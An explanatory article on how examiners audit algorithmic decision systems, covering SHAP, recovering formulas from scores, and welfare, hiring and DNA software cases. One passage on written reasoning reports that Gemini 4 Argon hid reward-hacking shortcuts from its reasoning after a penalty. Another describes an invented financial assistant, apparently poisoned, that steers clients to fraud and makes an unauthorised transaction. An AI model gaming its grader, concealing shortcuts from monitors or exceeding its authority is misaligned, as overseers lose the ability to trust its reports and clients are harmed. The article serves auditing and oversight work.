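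SHAP uses a method from game theory for dividing the credit for a team's success. It starts from a comparison person, switches the inputs to the claimant's values one at a time, and credits each input with any resulting change in the result. The credit depends on the order of the switches, so SHAP averages over all possible orders (24 for four inputs). In practice, the software usually samples these calculations and uses many comparison people.

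The choice of comparison person can make a large difference to SHAP's results. Both comparison people in the next table are over 30, have a good command of the language and have not moved, and the office would not investigate either of them. The table shows what share of the decision to investigate the 26-year-old is attributed to each input by SHAP.

| Comparison person | Missed appointments | Recent move | Weak language | Under 30 |
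|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has missed no appointments | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Has missed one appointment | 1/12 | 1/12 | 5/12 | 5/12 |

Both rows are calculated correctly from the same formula. An office that wanted to emphasise the claimant's own conduct could choose the first comparison, which makes missed appointments look four times as important. Neither row shows the claimant that being young counted only because of weak language skills.

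Casper and colleagues consider black-box explanations unreliable in general. They cite research showing that many such methods fail to identify which inputs cause a decision, and that a dishonest owner can exploit them to make a harmful decision look innocent. Asking a language model to explain itself is no more reliable, since the reasons it gives often don't match how it reached its answer. LIME and SHAP can still help an examiner choose which matched pairs to try next. If they show a large weight on language, the examiner can change that input alone and see whether the decision changes.

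### What black-box audits miss

Rare behaviour is hard to find by testing. If a rule affects one claimant in 10,000, an audit of 1,000 random cases will miss it about nine times in ten. Choosing unusual cases improves the odds only if the examiner guesses which kind of case the rule affects. A system or its owner may also behave differently under test than in ordinary use.

An audit can also go out of date without anyone outside noticing. The owner may retrain the model, lower the threshold or add an input the day after the examiner finishes. The examiner can send the same test set every month and look for changes in the outputs. This works well when an update affects many cases, but it misses updates that affect only cases outside the test set.

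When an examiner finds a problem, the outputs seldom reveal its cause. If the benefits office investigates too many young people, the fault may lie in the parameters, in the past cases from which the office derived them, or in the way staff record missed appointments, and each requires a different repair. Cen and Alur note that a black-box audit doesn't show the owner how to correct the problem or reveal the developers' intentions, which many laws take into account.

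Finally, examiners may not know exactly what they have tested. A dispute over chatbots before the American elections of November 2026 shows how this can happen. It concerns information for voters, not decisions about people, but a benefits office that used a language model to read letters could face the same question. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) presents the study, commissioned by the non-profit Innovating for the Public Good, in which researchers collected 151,872 answers from seven AI services, including ChatGPT, Claude and Copilot.

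Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) summarises a report for the broadcaster NPR. In the October data, 13.9% of answers about how to vote were wrong or out of date, and 5.9% contained errors that could mislead a voter, for instance into missing a deadline. Claude was wrong about one time in three, Copilot one in four and ChatGPT one in ten.

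Anthropic, which makes Claude, questioned whether the test reflected what voters see. It said part of the test had used its developer interface, where some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive (McQue, 2026, *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, NPR). This interface lets programmers send questions to a model directly, without the public website. The non-profit replied that it had got similar results on the website. Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's election answers, so the October figure for Copilot may already have been out of date when voters read it.

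Companies had raised a similar objection two years earlier. In January 2024, about 50 election officials, researchers and other experts tested five models through developer interfaces and rated half of the answers inaccurate. In a Las Vegas Sun article, the organisers acknowledged that these interfaces don't always give the same answers as the public chatbots. Fortune (2024) reported that Meta called the findings "meaningless" for this reason.

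Testing the public website avoids the objection. *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides* (Schaul and Duncan, 2026) describes a Washington Post investigation that tested six popular chatbots with addresses in every American county. In more than 3,000 voter guides, the chatbots failed to name the address's congressional district 48% of the time. But websites are slower to test at scale, and they too can change from one day to the next. An examiner who uses a developer interface for speed can repeat a random sample of the test on the website, and should publish the date, interface and settings for both. Only the company's records can show which model version and safeguards produced a particular answer.

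## Auditing with partial access to the internals

In the matched pairs sent to the invented benefits office, weak language skills made no difference to the decision about someone over 30 who had missed two appointments and recently moved. If the office also reveals its scores, the same two queries return 0.289 for the person with good language skills and 0.426 for the person with weak skills. Weak language skills therefore raise the score about two thirds of the way from 0.289 to the threshold of 0.5, and a small increase from any other factor could trigger an investigation.

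Scores are often the easiest internals for an owner to share, because the computer calculates them anyway. (COMPAS scores are a different case, since courts receive the score itself as the output.)

### Recovering a formula from its scores

The examiner can learn more by converting each score into log-odds, the natural logarithm of the score divided by one minus the score. This reverses the last step of the office's calculation and recovers the total z. Here ln(0.289/0.711) = −0.9 and ln(0.426/0.574) = −0.3. The difference is 0.6, which is the parameter for weak language in the formula.

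Five well-chosen queries recover all five parameters:

| Claimant | Score | Log-odds | Parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| No missed appointments, no recent move, good language, 30 or over | 0.0474 | −3.0 | Starting value: −3 |
| The same, but one missed appointment | 0.0998 | −2.2 | Missed appointment: 0.8 |
| The same as the first, but a recent move | 0.0759 | −2.5 | Recent move: 0.5 |
| The same as the first, but weak language | 0.0832 | −2.4 | Weak language: 0.6 |
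| The same as the first, but weak language and under 30 | 0.2315 | −1.2 | Weak language and under 30 together: a further 1.2 |

This works only if the examiner knows the form of the formula, including that age counts only in combination with language. An examiner who isn't sure of that can send a sixth query, for someone under 30 with good language skills. A score of 0.0474 would confirm that age alone adds nothing. If any two inputs might interact, the examiner needs 11 queries for four inputs (one for the starting value, four for the inputs and six for the pairs) and 154 for 17 inputs.

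An examiner can use the recovered formula to recalculate any claimant's score, find which correction to a file would have changed the decision, and predict whom a lower threshold would affect.

Scores also make small samples go further. Detecting that an office investigates 15% of one group and 10% of another takes about 680 people per group. Suppose the examiner instead compares average scores, and scores within each group have a standard deviation of 0.2. To detect a gap of 0.05 with the same significance level and power, the examiner needs

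n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2 × 0.2² / 0.05²

or about 250 people per group. However, a gap in average scores is not necessarily a gap in treatment. If it arises only among people who score far below 0.5, it changes nobody's decision unless the office lowers the threshold.

### Why owners hold scores back

A competitor could use the same five queries to copy the formula, and a fraudster could use them to learn which answers keep a score below 0.5. Rounding the scores protects the owner a little. With two decimals, the scores in the table for a recent move and for weak language both become 0.08, and the examiner would estimate both parameters at 0.5. But near the threshold, the same change in z changes the score more, so rounding hides less. From the first two people's scores, rounded to 0.29 and 0.43, the examiner would still estimate the parameter for weak language at 0.61.

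Larger models are much harder to recover. A model with 500 decision trees, like Rotterdam's, has no single parameter for missed appointments, and a neural network has too many weights to solve for. An examiner can still use the scores to train a surrogate model, but then has to check how closely it matches the original.

Companies with large language models have a reason to withhold word probabilities. Charnock and colleagues cite research that used them to work out details of a model's architecture, including its hidden dimension, which is how many internal numbers the model uses in its last step to calculate a score for every word it could write next. If the hidden dimension is 5,000 and there are 100,000 possible words, the 100,000 scores can vary in at most 5,000 independent ways. Someone who collects enough outputs can count those ways and so learn the hidden dimension. This may reveal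 a secret about the model's design, but it doesn't show how the model treats people.

Access to the probabilities mainly reduces the effect of chance on an examiner's results. Suppose the benefits office has a language model read a claimant's letter and answer "weak" or "good", and the probability of "weak" is 55%. An examiner who sees only the replies would need 1,000 of them to estimate that figure to within about three percentage points, while one who can see the probabilities needs only one query. If a foreign-sounding name raised the probability to 58%, the examiner could see the difference with one query for each version of the letter, but detecting it from replies alone would take more than 4,000 for each. The advantage shrinks if the model writes out its reasoning first, because the probability of the answer then depends on the reasoning it happened to write.

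### The variables and weights of the French score

A list of input variables shows an examiner whether a system uses a characteristic such as nationality directly. In its request for documents, La Quadrature du Net (2022) asked the French family benefits offices for the variables' weights as well as the variables themselves. The offices had published almost nothing about either.

The welfare offices first sent code in which almost all the variable names were hidden. They argued that fraudsters who knew the criteria could prepare files to get round them, but France's commission on access to administrative documents forced them to release more. La Quadrature du Net's *Scoring of welfare beneficiaries*, published in November 2023, presents the formulas the organisation eventually obtained for two retired versions of the score, used from 2010 to 2014 and from 2014 to 2018. Six variables were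 still hidden in the older version and three in the newer. The offices refused to hand over the version then in use.

The score works much like the invented one. According to a document from the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of the French parliament, the computer adds up coefficients between −0.81 and +0.89 and converts the total into a number between 0 and 1. Since La Quadrature du Net had most of the formula, it could calculate scores without sending queries. It invented five families with two children each, filled in about thirty variables for every family and calculated their scores. A well-off family scored much lower than one in which both parents received the minimum income benefit, or one in which a parent with a disability worked and received the disability allowance.

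The calculation also revealed effects that the variables' names might not suggest. The formula put single parents at a disadvantage, though it had no variable for single mothers. One input was the number of months that the heads of the household had worked in the past year, which could total 24 for a couple but at most 12 for a single parent.

Events such as moving house also mattered much more to some families than to others. The well-off family's score started so close to zero that a move could not bring it near the threshold for a check, while a family on the minimum income benefit might cross it. Any formula of this type has the same effect. At the invented office, a recent move raises the score of someone with no other risk factors from 0.05 to 0.08. For a claimant under 30 with weak language skills and one missed appointment, it raises the score from 0.40 to 0.52, which leads to an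 investigation.

La Quadrature du Net could now explain much of why the retired versions of the score targeted particular files, although a director at the offices had defended the score as neutral because "no one can explain why a file is targeted".

La Quadrature du Net had no claimants' records, so it could not tell how many real households resembled its five families, how often the score was wrong, or whom staff went on to check. Filling in the variables also required many assumptions, so it describes the scores as indicative only. Its analysis differed from the reconstructions that Zaccour and colleagues simulated, which start from people's records, and was weaker than the Rotterdam investigation, where reporters had both the formula and the data.

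La Quadrature du Net thinks that debates over individual variables can be a distraction. The model is meant to predict overpayments, which mostly come from mistakes in declarations, and these mistakes are most common where benefits have complicated rules. Any model that predicts overpayments well will therefore select many poor households, and the offices can replace a sensitive variable with more acceptable ones that have the same effect. This is a good argument against judging a score by its list of variables, but the weights are still useful because they show how strongly a particular version of the model affects a particular family.

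The organisation's access also fell behind the system in use. According to a court filing by La Quadrature du Net (2026), the offices published a new version on 15 January 2026 and were still defending the secrecy of the disputed code five days later. On 28 January, the organisation asked for the version used at the time of the decision it was challenging. When it filed in February, it had received no answer and still did not know that version's variables or multipliers.

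### The audit of pymetrics' hiring software

The American company pymetrics screens job applicants with twelve computer games, using models to identify people who play like a client's best employees. It voluntarily gave a team from Northeastern University access for an audit in the summer of 2020, and *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, 2021) reports that audit.

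The company said that every model it released complied with the four-fifths rule, an American hiring guideline. Under this rule, the group with the lowest pass rate should pass at least 80% as often as the group with the highest. For example, if 50% of men pass, at least 40% of women should pass.

The auditors received the source code and eight notebooks, which are documents that combine code with its results. One notebook was a blank template, six came from recent client projects, and the last came from a client project and included the data used to train and test the model. Most of this is outside-the-box material, but for that last project the auditors could also run the model. They worked on a virtual machine separate from the company's live systems, and watched an employee train and release a model to confirm that the process matched what they had studied. They didn't need tools such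 as LIME or SHAP, because they had the code and the company used models that people can interpret.

The auditors found that the code applied the four-fifths rule correctly and that the models did not use sex or ethnicity as inputs. They then tried to cheat the system by manipulating the employee data, as a dishonest client might. Every route through the code ended at the fairness test. Some of the resulting models failed the test, and in other cases the software removed the bias.

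The auditors also checked how the company handled missing data, since people sometimes skip part of a game. The software filled each gap with the median value for all players. This could have distorted the fairness test, because some groups had more gaps than others and played differently. The auditors tried several other methods of filling the gaps, and the model still complied with the rule, even when the threshold let only the top fifth of players pass.

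The software let employees upload a model without testing it for bias. Someone who could only play the games could not have discovered this weakness. To guard against it, the company relied on a checklist of more than 100 questions and a review by a second employee, which the auditors considered reasonable protection.

The auditors could not establish whether the people in the fairness test resembled real applicants. The test used past players who had volunteered their sex and ethnicity, and a model that treats those players evenly might not treat the applicants to a particular job evenly. The company supplied an internal study and summary figures, which partly reassured the auditors. It also said it repeated the test on real applicants after a model's release, but the audit did not cover those tests.

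The agreed scope did not cover whether the games predict how well someone will do a job, which matters a great deal to a rejected applicant. It also excluded combinations of sex and ethnicity. Suppose a model passed 30% of Black women, 70% of Black men, 70% of white women and 30% of white men, with equal numbers in each group. Men and women would pass at the same rate, and so would Black and white applicants, but Black women would pass less than half as often as Black men.

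This was a hired audit by Cen and Alur's definition. The company paid for it through a grant to the university before seeing the findings, and the auditors kept the right to publish bad results after giving it 30 days to fix any problems. Four of the paper's eight authors worked for pymetrics, though the paper states that they did not alter the audit's methods or results. *We're using AI more and more for hiring* (Engler, 2021) examined early audits of hiring algorithms and the incentives involved, and concluded that auditing alone will not produce accountability. The agreed scope is one reason to think so, because pymetrics helped decide which questions the auditors would ask, even though they answered those questions carefully.

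### Logs and system prompts

If a claimant disputes a decision and the benefits office's log shows that the computer recorded three missed appointments when there were only two, an examiner can correct the number and recalculate the score.

For a language model, the system prompt can be just as informative. Suppose the office's prompt included an instruction to classify any letter with more than three spelling mistakes as "weak". An examiner could read this instruction in a few seconds, but might need hundreds of queries to discover it without seeing the prompt. But the prompt shows only what the office asked for, so the examiner would still have to test whether the model follows it.

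Dehghantanha and Homayoun use an invented incident to show how much such records can reveal. A financial firm uses another company's language model as an assistant. The assistant can look up documents and clients' past conversations, and carry out transactions after automatic checks. Over several weeks it begins to steer clients towards a fraudulent product, and eventually it makes an unauthorised transaction. Someone might have tampered with the model's fine-tuning examples, planted a false document, or hidden instructions in a message. The cause could also be a model update or a weakness in the transaction checks.

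| Investigator | What it can collect | What it can establish | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The firm (grey-box) | Logs, prompts, client histories, the stored documents, records of transactions and checks | The suspicious document does not produce the behaviour by itself, and the checks ran as configured | Medium |
| The model's maker (white-box) | The weights, fine-tuning data and training settings as well | Corrupted fine-tuning examples are linked to the steering | High |
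| The regulator (black-box) | Reported outputs, and whatever the firm hands over | The harmful behaviour is systematic, but it could come from the model or from its inputs | Low |

The firm's findings narrow the search but don't clear the firm. A document that is harmless by itself might still have an effect when combined with a client's message. If the checks ran as configured but an unauthorised transaction went through, the firm may have configured them badly.

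The maker's high rating also calls for some caution. The maker is investigating its own product, and Dehghantanha and Homayoun describe methods for tracing behaviour back to training data as often approximate and difficult for others to reproduce. No one has yet tested their procedure on a collection of real investigations, so the ratings are reasoned judgements rather than measured success rates.

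Investigators also have to act quickly. The full text that the model received, including the system prompt and any documents it looked up, usually disappears once the request ends unless somebody logs it, and the stored documents keep changing. In the invented incident, the regulator preserves transcripts and the reported version number, then learns that the maker has already updated the model, so it can no longer test the version that misled the clients. Weights and training data last longer and are often more useful for explaining what happened, but the maker usually doesn't share them, so the people who first notice the harm are often the least able to find its cause.

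Dehghantanha and Homayoun want companies to provide a verifiable, time-stamped record that links each output to the model version, settings and documents behind it. The EU's AI Act, which applies in stages, requires high-risk systems to record events automatically, in enough detail for someone to reconstruct how the system functioned, and has rules on keeping the logs. But it does not yet define a way to prove which model version was running.

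### Written reasoning

The examiner would have an excellent lead if the model that reads claimants' letters wrote in its reasoning, "The name suggests a foreign background, so command of the language is probably weak". Charnock and colleagues note that written reasoning can also help examiners distinguish a model that cannot do a task from one that refuses or only appears to do badly. Reasoning that contains nothing suspicious is harder to interpret.

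An accident at Google shows why. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026), the company's account of its safety work on a new model, reports that in one training run Google accidentally applied a penalty meant to discourage shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. A shortcut here means getting a good grade without properly doing the task, for example by exploiting a flaw in the grading program.

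According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), terms related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning over the course of the run. But features of the solutions that usually indicate a shortcut became 26% more common, and the share of shortcuts the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

An examiner who relied on the model's reasoning would have drawn the wrong conclusion. Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start and 126 at the end, matching the 26% increase. The examiner would have found about 89 mentioned at the start and 80 at the end, and might have reported a 10% improvement.

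In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible to the grader, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. This suggests that the penalty caused the model to stop mentioning them. The evidence comes from a small run that was not part of any released model, so the exact percentages may not carry over to other systems. Cheng also reports that an earlier Google model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, is unusually good at controlling what it writes in its reasoning. Nobody knew this when it was released because the test that measures this ability did not exist yet.

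Examiners should ask owners whether any part of training rewarded or penalised the system's written reasoning. This is outside-the-box information, which examiners cannot learn from the text alone. They can also compare the reasoning with the results of matched-pair tests. If changing a claimant's name changes the system's answer but the reasoning mentions only spelling, the reasoning has left out something that affected the answer.

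### Activations without the weights

An owner can also let an examiner read some of a network's activations while keeping the weights private. The examiner can then use a probe, a simple classifier trained on those activations, to test whether the model represents claimants' nationality, even when nationality doesn't appear in its written reasoning. For example, the examiner might train the probe on activations from 1,500 letters by people of known nationality and test it on another 500.

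An examiner who is allowed to read the activations but not change them cannot use activation patching to test inside the network whether nationality affects the classification. Matched pairs of letters can partly make up for this, provided the examiner can change the clues to nationality in a letter without also changing how well it is written.

When the owner chooses which activations to share, a failed probe may mean that the information is absent or that it is in a layer the owner did not share. Even this limited access can be worth requesting. Charnock and colleagues cite research in which testers examined a model more effectively with access to its internal state than with queries alone.

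## Auditing with full access to the internals

An examiner who holds the whole model can calculate any score without the owner's help. Reporters from Lighthouse Reports gained this access in autumn 2022, when Rotterdam gave them the file containing its welfare fraud model. Lighthouse Reports' *Inside a Fraud Prediction Algorithm* had already described a partial audit based on the source code and documents, but without the finished model, nobody outside the city could calculate a claimant's score.

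Pulitzer Center's *How We Did It* (2023) describes two offers the city made during the year of negotiations. The city offered to create artificial training data, from which the reporters could have built a similar model. It also offered to let them run tests on the real data, on an offline computer in its basement, and take away only totals. Both offers fell through. When an independent committee heard the reporters' appeal, its chair asked whether the city could send the model as a PDF. Days later the city agreed to hand over the model file. With the training data that officials had already sent by accident, the reporters then had nearly everything except the results of the past investigations.

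Lighthouse Reports' *A detailed explainer on what we did and how we did it* describes a model that turns 315 inputs into a score between 0 and 1, using 500 decision trees with up to nine questions each. Rotterdam ranked its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients by score and typically investigated the 1,000 to 1,500 at the top. Anyone in the top 10% could expect an investigation, so the reporters counted those people as flagged. The city's own code used the same cut-off.

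### Scoring everyone twice

The reporters ran two tests on the 12,707 people in the training data. For the first, statistical parity, they scored everyone using their unaltered data and compared how often the model flagged different groups, such as women and men.

This doesn't show whether the model reacts to a person's sex or to something that goes with it, such as age. For the second test, which they call controlled statistical parity, the reporters made two copies of the data, one with everyone changed to a man and one with everyone changed to a woman, and left all other details alone. Then they scored both copies. As in a matched pair, the two versions of each person differed only in sex, so any difference in their scores could only come from that.

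| Trait | People who have the trait, compared with people who don't | The same people, with only this trait changed |
|---|---|---|
| Has not passed the Dutch language requirement | Flagged almost twice as often | Flagged more than 1.5 times as often |
| Is a parent | Flagged a little more than twice as often | Flagged at 1.09 times the average rate, with one child |
| Is a woman | Flagged slightly more often | Flagged 1.25 times as often |
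| Struggles financially | Flagged more than twice as often | No single figure |
| Has poor Dutch, measured by about 20 variables | No single figure | Flagged 2.2 times as often |

Comparing the columns shows that parents had high scores mostly because of other traits that tend to go with being a parent, such as having been in a relationship. Women's average score was only 0.01 higher than men's, but the gap nearly doubled when the reporters changed nothing except sex, so other differences between the men and women in the data had been hiding part of the effect. An audit of real decisions alone would have understated how much being a woman raised someone's score.

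Age had the strongest effect of all. By itself it could move the average score from 0.45 to 0.559, with the youngest scoring highest.

The reporters also changed several traits together, because the trees combine them. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the Suspicion Machine* (2023), a reprint of the story that Lighthouse Reports produced with *Wired*, starts with a typical 30-year-old man, who is at position 16,815 on the list of 30,000. Everyone above 27,000 is at risk of investigation. Changing him to a woman adds 4,542 places, two children add 2,134, the end of a long relationship adds 3,267, and trouble paying bills adds 1,959. This invented single mother, "Sara", ends up at position 28,717. The size of each step depends on the order of the changes, as with SHAP, so being a woman would not always add 4,542 places. The positions are also estimates, because the city supplied only the average and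 spread of its real scores, from which the reporters generated 30,000 artificial ones.

The largest gap came from combining the two profiles the reporters had studied. When they changed every record in the data to describe a migrant mother, the model flagged more than 26% of them, over five times as many as when they changed every record to describe a single Dutch man.

Changing records in this way can produce unrealistic records. If someone becomes a parent, for example, their number of children must also change. By reading the source code and inspecting the data, the reporters found more than 130 such dependencies and followed them in the tests. Some odd combinations remained, such as people over 60 with a small child, and the model's scores for them may mean little. The reporters repeated all the tests on synthetic records and mostly got similar results.

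### Which findings needed the model file

Most of these results came from running the model rather than reading its trees, although Lighthouse Reports says it took the algorithm apart "from the inside out". Someone who could send the city altered records and see the scores would have obtained the same numbers.

Trying just two values of each of the 315 variables for 12,707 people takes about 8 million scores, and a welfare office would probably not answer that many queries. Having the file also meant that every score came from the same version of the model, and that the city could not recognise test cases and treat them differently.

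| Finding | What the reporters needed | Could queries have produced it? |
|---|---|---|
| Poor Dutch more than doubles the chance of a flag | The model and people's records | Yes, with enough queries that return scores |
| The model flags parents about twice as often as others | The model and people's records | Yes, though a list of past scores would do |
| Men and women can face different questions in the same tree | The model file | No, though queries could show that sex changes the effect of other traits |
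| The training data included only 52 people under 27 | The training data | No |
| The city had written a test for bias and not run it | The code and the city's answer | No |

### What the development records added

The last two findings in the table came from outside-the-box material, which in Rotterdam was at least as revealing as the model. People under 27 made up about 7% of the city's welfare recipients, so a representative training set of 12,707 cases would have included around 880 of them. The actual set included only 52, even though the model relied on age more than on any other variable.

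The training data was also unrepresentative in that about half of the people in it had broken a rule, compared with 21% in a random sample. The city had chosen some of them at random, some after anonymous tips, and some through themed checks, such as checks on all the men in one postcode area. If neighbours reported women more often than men and the tips were usually right, the model would learn that women break the rules more often, even if they don't. The city declined to explain in detail how it had selected people, so nobody outside could check whether something like this had happened.

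The records also showed that 54 of the variables were caseworkers' subjective judgements. In one comment field, the software recorded any comment as 1 and an empty field as 0, so "shows no desire to achieve results" had the same effect as "shows desire to achieve results". The caseworkers' manual did not mention that the model used their comments.

In the city's internal tests, the model was 50% better at finding fraud than random selection. "Fraud" here included honest mistakes, which the model could not distinguish from deliberate cheating. If the 50% refers to the share of investigations that find something, about 32 of every 100 people flagged would have broken a rule and the other 68 would have been investigated for nothing. Random selection would have found 21. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethicist who reviewed the city's performance curve for the reporters, called the model "essentially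 random guessing". That is somewhat harsher than the 50% figure suggests, but both support the view that the model was too weak for its purpose.

The unused test for bias is harder to interpret. Rotterdam's code included a script to check whether the top 10% contained too many people of a particular sex, age, district or relationship status. The city confirmed that it had never run this script, but its director of income said it had run similar tests, found some groups over-represented, and then removed some variables. The city kept using the model until late 2021. That year, a member of the city's government said there was "no bias in both the input and output". An examiner with access only to the model could have shown that this was wrong, but would not have known that the city's own tests had already shown it.

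A public description cannot replace either kind of material. In Algorithm Register's *Re-examining benefit recipients*, the Dutch government's online entry on the system, Rotterdam states that the algorithm did not process information such as age, but age was the most important variable in the version that the reporters received. The entry is available in English only as a machine translation. The city built a new model every year, and the reporters received the last one it used. According to the entry, the city later tried to develop a better model but gave up because it could not rule out bias related to origin.

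The reporters had the model, the code and the data, but the city withheld the labels, which record whether each person in the training data had broken a rule. Without the labels, the reporters could not calculate false positive rates for women and men, or for any other groups, so they could not calculate average odds difference either. They therefore could not rule out that the model was equally accurate for both sexes and flagged women more often because women in Rotterdam really were overpaid more often.

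The labels alone would not have settled this either, because they come from investigations that may have concentrated on certain groups. The fairest comparison would use only people the city had picked at random, and the reporters did not know who they were. They therefore have strong evidence of what the model responded to, but not of whether those responses were justified. For some purposes, knowing what the model responded to is enough. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights has found that selecting people as high-risk because of their language is indirect discrimination by origin, and Rotterdam concluded after criticism that its language variables were an unacceptable proxy for migrant background.

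### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tried to avoid these faults. Its model, Smart Check, was meant to pick out welfare applications that deserved investigation, a choice caseworkers otherwise make. The city published its plans, consulted experts and welfare recipients, and tested for bias before using the model. When Lighthouse Reports requested the documents and code in 2023, the city released them at once.

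Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* describes an explainable boosting machine, the readable type of model from the bicycle rental experiment. It had 15 inputs, such as earlier benefits and the applicant's assets, and excluded sex, nationality and age. Applications scoring above 0.56 went to an investigator. The model was far simpler than Rotterdam's, and an examiner could see how each input affected the score. But because nationality was not an input, nobody could tell from the model alone whether it treated Dutch and foreign applicants alike. That depended on how assets, addresses and past benefits differed between the two groups, which only data about real applicants could show.

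European data protection law kept the city from handing over such data. Instead, the reporters designed tests, the city ran them on the real records, and the reporters received counts of right and wrong predictions for eight ways of dividing the applicants. The first version of the model gave these results:

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants whom the model flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
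| Share of flagged applicants who did not need investigating | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| Share of all applicants whom the model wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share wrongly flagged among those who did not need investigating | 25.9% | 43.9% |

The model disadvantaged Dutch applicants by the second measure and non-Dutch applicants by the other three. The city chose the third because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. This measure shows a smaller gap than the fourth because fewer of the non-Dutch applicants had applications that did not need investigating. The figures imply a share of 40% for non-Dutch applicants in this data and 53% for Dutch ones. Multiplying those shares by the fourth row gives the third. Among applicants whose applications did not need investigating, non-Dutch applicants were 1.7 times as likely as Dutch ones to be flagged, although the city's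 measure put the gap at 1.3.

The city then reweighted the training data. Among past applicants who had deserved an investigation, it gave more weight to those with a Western nationality and less to the others. Among applicants who had not deserved one, it did the opposite. This weakened the link the model could learn between a non-Western background and a faulty application. When the city tested the new version, the gap in wrongful flags had almost disappeared.

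In 2023 the city used the new version on nearly 1,600 live applications, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). The bias returned in the opposite direction. The model now wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, and women 22% more often than men. It also sent more people to investigators than caseworkers had, without finding a noticeably higher share of faulty applications. In November 2023 the city ended the project, which had cost roughly €500,000 plus €35,000 for a consulting firm.

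Openness made it possible to explain part of this failure. More than half of the past cases in the training data were labelled "investigation worthy", but caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people. A model trained on such data predicts far too many faulty applications, and a threshold higher than 0.56 would probably have reduced the number of needless investigations. The reporters also had results from before and after the reweighting, which Casper and colleagues recommend giving to examiners so that they can judge a repair. The city had not looked for a bias against full-time parents, but these results showed that the model wrongly flagged them more often than other people even before the reweighting, and that the reweighting widened the gap.

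Nobody has fully explained why the bias changed direction. Chance may be part of the reason, since there were fewer than 1,600 applications to divide into groups. The counts are also open to doubt because the reporters had to trust the city to run their tests properly, and the city could not exactly reproduce some of its own earlier results. The reporters saw no sign that the city had altered any figures.

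In Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination*, an interview from April 2026, the researcher Hilde Weerts argues that one can only really establish discrimination after it has occurred. Amsterdam's experience partly supports this, since the second version of the city's system passed its test but failed in use. However, the city's first test found bias in a trial that had no consequences for applicants, so early testing can prevent some harm.

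*Researchworthiness*, the city's public description of the model in the Algorithm Register, was last changed in September 2025 and still states that the model treats groups more equally than the existing process and selects applications better than staff do. Amsterdam has gone back to selection by caseworkers, who were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals, according to the city's own analysis. That bias may be harder to correct, because nobody can inspect a caseworker's judgment the way they can inspect a model's parameters.

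### Reading the code of a DNA program

When people write a system's rules by hand, the source code is the model, and an expert who reads it may find a step that no document mentions. This happened with the Forensic Statistical Tool (FST), a program that New York City's Office of Chief Medical Examiner used from 2011 in about 1,350 criminal cases. Its result can strongly influence a jury.

The FST analyses mixtures of several people's DNA, such as those found on a gun. It calculates a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the laboratory's findings if the suspect's DNA is in the mixture, divided by their probability if it is not. A ratio above 1 counts against the suspect, and one below 1 counts in the suspect's favour. The program calculates a ratio for each of 15 places in the genome and multiplies them together. The laboratory describes a product between 10 and 100 as "moderate"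 support for the prosecution's hypothesis, one between 100 and 1,000 as "strong", and anything higher as "very strong".

For years the laboratory refused to let defence experts see the code, even under a duty of confidentiality. In *U.S. v. Johnson*, a case about two guns hidden in a Bronx apartment, the program had produced ratios of 156 and 66 million. ABA Journal's *Federal judge releases DNA software source code* reports that in July 2016 Judge Valerie Caproni found the code relevant and issued a protective order, which let the defence examine it but not discuss it in public. ProPublica's *Federal Judge Unseals New York Crime Lab's Software for Analyzing DNA Evidence* quotes the conclusion of the defence's expert, computer scientist Nathaniel Adams, that "the correctness of the behavior of the FST software should be seriously questioned". In October 2017 Caproni lifted the order at ProPublica's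 request, and ProPublica published the code.

*The Right To Confront Your Accusers* (Matthews, Babaeianjelodar and colleagues, 2019) prints the function that caused the most concern. For each place in the genome, the function adds up the frequencies of the sample's DNA variants in each of four population groups. If the sum reaches 97% in any group, the program removes that place from the calculation without telling the user. The laboratory's published descriptions of its method did not include this step.

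Such a place is usually weak evidence. A person inherits two variants at each place, so if the variants in the sample make up 97% of those in a population, about 94% of its members (0.97²) would fit by chance. But if an innocent suspect is among the other 6%, dropping the place removes evidence in their favour. Suppose the 15 ratios multiply to 60 and one of them is 0.5. If the program drops that one, the product becomes 120, and the laboratory's description changes from "moderate" to "strong".

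To measure the effect, Matthews and colleagues ran two copies of the program, one with the function and one with it switched off. They needed the code to do this. They used the 439 mixtures from the laboratory's validation study, whose true contributors are known. The function removed data in 104 of them, or 24%.

Matthews and colleagues then took 40 of the affected mixtures and compared each with 700 people whose DNA was not in it. They conclude that the function skews results towards wrongly including such people, but the counts in their appendix are less clear. The function moved 43 of the 28,000 comparisons into a category less favourable to the innocent person and 73 into a more favourable one. A handful of people moved from the right side of 1 to the wrong side, and about as many moved the other way. Adams and two lawyers from defence organisations co-wrote the paper, which is a reason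 to look at the counts as well as the conclusion. They call the number of affected results modest, and found no sign that the laboratory had meant to harm defendants.

The strongest criticism is that the change was kept secret, whatever its average effect. A defendant whose result had changed had no way of finding out. A laboratory official explained in a 2017 affidavit that staff had found a mathematical problem soon after the launch, taken the program offline and had parts of it rewritten. They ran a "performance check" on the new version but not another full validation study, and did not inform the state commission that had approved the program. The laboratory considered this unnecessary because the method had not changed, and it continued to defend the program as reliable.

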